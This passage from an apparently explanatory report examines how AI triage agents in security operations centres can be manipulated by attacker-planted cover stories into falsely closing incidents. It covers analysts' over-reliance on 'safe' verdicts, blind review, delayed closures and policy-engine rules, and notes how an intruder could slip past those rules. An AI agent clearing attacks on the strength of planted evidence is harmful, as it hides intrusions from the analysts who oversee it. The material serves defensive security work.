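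AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model that runs it. It did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but it caught only 9% of attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B. In a second set of logs with different kinds of attack, AIDA with GPT-4.1 caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

None of these tests included text planted to mislead a model. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA may decide wrongly when an attacker has influenced the evidence, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

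AIDA's design may protect only partly against cover stories. The Adversary checks whether the ledger supports each claim in the proposal, which should catch an invented search result. But the Adversary and the Judge read the same evidence as the Strategist, including whatever the attacker wrote. In the finance server case, a Judge looking for positive evidence of harmless activity might accept the computer's name as that evidence. The dismissal rule would be much stronger if the evidence had to come from a record the attacker cannot write to.

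### What analysts do with a "safe" verdict

Human approval is one safeguard. The agent proposes to close a case, and an analyst confirms or refuses. How well this works depends on how often the analyst rejects wrong proposals.

Antipov (2026) opens *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, by claiming that analysts who had been told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The figure most likely comes from Bono's trial at Microsoft, where the ratio was 2.7.

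Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts, none of them Microsoft employees, into three groups. The first 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and its explanation, with the emails it had judged malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 received the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved, which let Bono separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdict.

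Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one phishing email that Bono had relabelled as harmless. Its explanation came from a genuine email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation written for a real Microsoft 365 message. As noted earlier, 46% of analysts who saw the verdict missed the phishing email, compared with 17% of those who worked without AI. With one such email per analyst, these percentages represent only about 26 and nine wrong answers. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the true ratio could easily be nearer two or four than the observed 2.7.

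The agent's verdict had a clear effect on the analysts only when it was "not malicious". When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, but 48% of those who judged the email on their own also called it malicious. The effect of a "not malicious" verdict is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to prevent false closures, because that is the verdict the analyst has to question.

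Their trust was also reasonable. Bono had told the group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and in the experiment this was true. An attacker who can make the agent close incidents exploits this record by making the attack one of the few that it wrongly clears.

Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has judged harmless, since they tend to agree with it. This is reasonable on efficiency grounds, but more than half of the analysts caught the agent's wrong verdict, and no one would catch it if the agent closed the email by itself.

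Evidence from a working SOC is thinner. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts while analysts close the tickets. On seven tickets, the companion called the activity malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of those drafts was a clear mistake by the companion. No analyst overturned a "benign" draft. The companion may never have wrongly drafted one, or the analysts may have accepted its mistakes. Comparing verdicts cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the draft and the final verdict would agree in both cases.

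Practitioners seem to worry more about AI wrongly confirming a threat than wrongly dismissing one. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, says respondents are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm a true positive.

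### Review without the verdict

A blind second review avoids the agent's influence because the reviewer sees the evidence but not the agent's verdict, confidence or note, and decides the case from scratch. The group that worked without AI in Bono's study is the closest available measurement of how well this would work.

Its results allow a rough estimate of the cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, an agent with the accuracy that Bono used in the trial would close about 881, including 24 phishing emails. The table applies the trial's error rates and working speeds to those 881. (Bono's paper labels the times per email as seconds, but they match the totals only as minutes.)

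| Review of the 881 closures | Analyst time | Phishing emails caught (of 24) | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer sees the agent's verdict | about 26 hours | 13 | about 120 |
| Reviewer does not see it | about 35 hours | 20 | about 300 |

Blind review catches seven more phishing emails, but it also raises far more false alarms. Analysts who worked alone called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while those who saw the agent's correct verdict called 14% malicious. The agent's advice made analysts better at recognising harmless emails but worse at noticing the agent's mistakes. The trial's performance bonus paid four times as much for catching a phishing email as for correctly clearing a harmless one, which may also have made analysts quicker to call an email malicious.

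Few teams could review every closure blind, but they could review a sample that way. In the earlier example of 2,000 weekly closures, reviewers who saw the agent's explanation and checked a random 5% had about an 8% chance of catching one of three induced closures. Blind review raises that chance to about 12%. The sample's size is still the main limit, so blind review is more useful for closures that an audit query or the closing policy has flagged.

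The case system makes it harder to keep a reviewer blind to the agent's verdict, because a case marked "resolved, false positive" shows that verdict before the reviewer has read any evidence. The team would have to copy the evidence into a new case without the agent's fields, and preferably mix it with untriaged alerts so that the reviewer can't assume the agent closed every case.

A reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's verdict can still be misled by the cover story. They will see the same computer name in the finance server log as the agent did, and may find it just as plausible. The reviewer therefore also needs access to the ticket system and enough time to use it.

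### Narrower rights to change cases

The remaining safeguards restrict what the agent can do in the case system, regardless of what it concludes. Antipov argues that permission to end an investigation needs stricter limits than permission to conduct one. He also distinguishes closing a single alert from ending the investigation, since a false alarm may belong to a case that still needs work. An agent could therefore be allowed to close individual alerts but not the whole case.

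The strictest version lets the agent only propose closures, which a person must approve. Bono's analysts took about two minutes to judge each prepared email. At that speed, approving 2,000 closures a week would take about 60 hours. At 15 minutes a case, it would take 500 hours. In Canale's simulation of containment, having a person review every alert required 76 reviews a day, compared with six when software acted on the model's verdicts. Reviewing every alert contained 32 attacks instead of 17, but took a median of 29 minutes instead of nine.

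Many teams do not have time to review every closure an agent proposes. Antipov cites a survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, in which companies left 63% of their alerts unhandled. Staff without enough time will either let the agent's proposals pile up or approve them unread. Requiring approval only for some closures, such as those on important servers, is more realistic.

Delaying closures takes less analyst time. The agent records its verdict as a comment, but the case stays open for a set time, such as 48 hours. If no related alert arrives in that time, the case closes without review. Otherwise, an analyst reviews it. With 2,000 closures a week and a 48-hour delay, about 570 cases would be waiting at any moment, so analysts would need a separate view to keep them out of the main queue. If related alerts arrived for one in 20 cases, analysts would have about 100 extra cases to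 review each week.

On the finance server, the delay would have lasted until early Monday morning. The login case would still have been open when the payroll alert fired on Sunday night, and Defender could have merged the two automatically, but only if the agent had also left the owner and classification unchanged. The delay would not have saved the payroll files, and an intruder who waited three days would avoid it. No published test appears to measure how many false closures a delay would catch.

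Merging cases also needs a limit. The software could block a merge unless the two cases share an account or machine that the company itself has identified or, for phishing, the same reported message. Each blocked merge leaves an extra case for an analyst to read or merge by hand. If the rule wrongly kept 40 reports of one newsletter apart, an analyst would spend over an hour on the 39 extra cases, at two minutes each.

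This limit partly conflicts with the need to keep the queue short. Canale suggests merging related alerts into incidents, because graph-based detection opens more than four bundles of alerts for every attack it finds. But one wrong decision can then affect several alerts, as described earlier. A team can avoid this by showing analysts related alerts as one case while requiring the agent to separately justify closing each alert.

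### Checks at the tool call

These restrictions need to be enforced where the model's output cannot override them. The tests of prompt-level defences showed that the prompt is a poor place for them. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists write in guidance for companies with AI agents that "the model is never the control", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

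One recommended safeguard is to deny every action by default when the agent calls a tool. Before an action runs, a separate program called a policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, checks what the action would affect and what could go wrong. High-impact actions go to a person however confident the model is, while low-impact actions run unattended if the model's confidence is high.

Closing a case can look like a low-impact action in this scheme because it disrupts nobody, so a company has to judge a closure by what it could hide.

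The guidance also warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside the company, a combination that lets data leak out. An attacker can cause a false closure with only the untrusted content and the agent's permission to change the case, so a triage agent that cannot send anything out is still vulnerable.

The table lists illustrative rules that a policy engine could apply to a triage agent. The guidance as reported includes no workload figures for checks like these.

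| Action the agent requests | Example rule | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs or add a comment | Allow | None |
| Resolve one alert | Allow after a delay if the original severity was low or medium, the risk score is below the limit and any cited ticket is valid | An analyst handles each refused closure |
| Resolve a whole case | Send to an analyst | One approval per case |
| Lower the severity | Send to an analyst | One approval per change |
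| Merge two cases | Allow only if they share an identifier the company assigned | An analyst handles each refused merge |

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. A rule that depends on the ticket system, for example, will block legitimate closures whenever engineers open their tickets late.

The policy engine must take its facts from the detection tools and the company's own records. If it reads the severity or ticket status from the agent's request, a manipulated agent can supply values that pass.

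Two other measures in the guidance are less suited to this problem. Circuit breakers suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, such as an unusual number of actions. They could stop an agent that suddenly closed hundreds of cases, but three induced closures among 2,000 would not trip them. Unlike denying actions by default, which works from the first day, rules for detecting unusual agent behaviour need at least 30 days of data, and the agent is already closing cases during that time.

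On the finance server, the example rules would have blocked the closure at 2:14 because the detection rule had opened a high-severity case. If the intruder had instead taken an action that raised only a medium-severity alert and used a cover story that cited no ticket, the agent could have closed the alert after the delay without breaking any of the rules.
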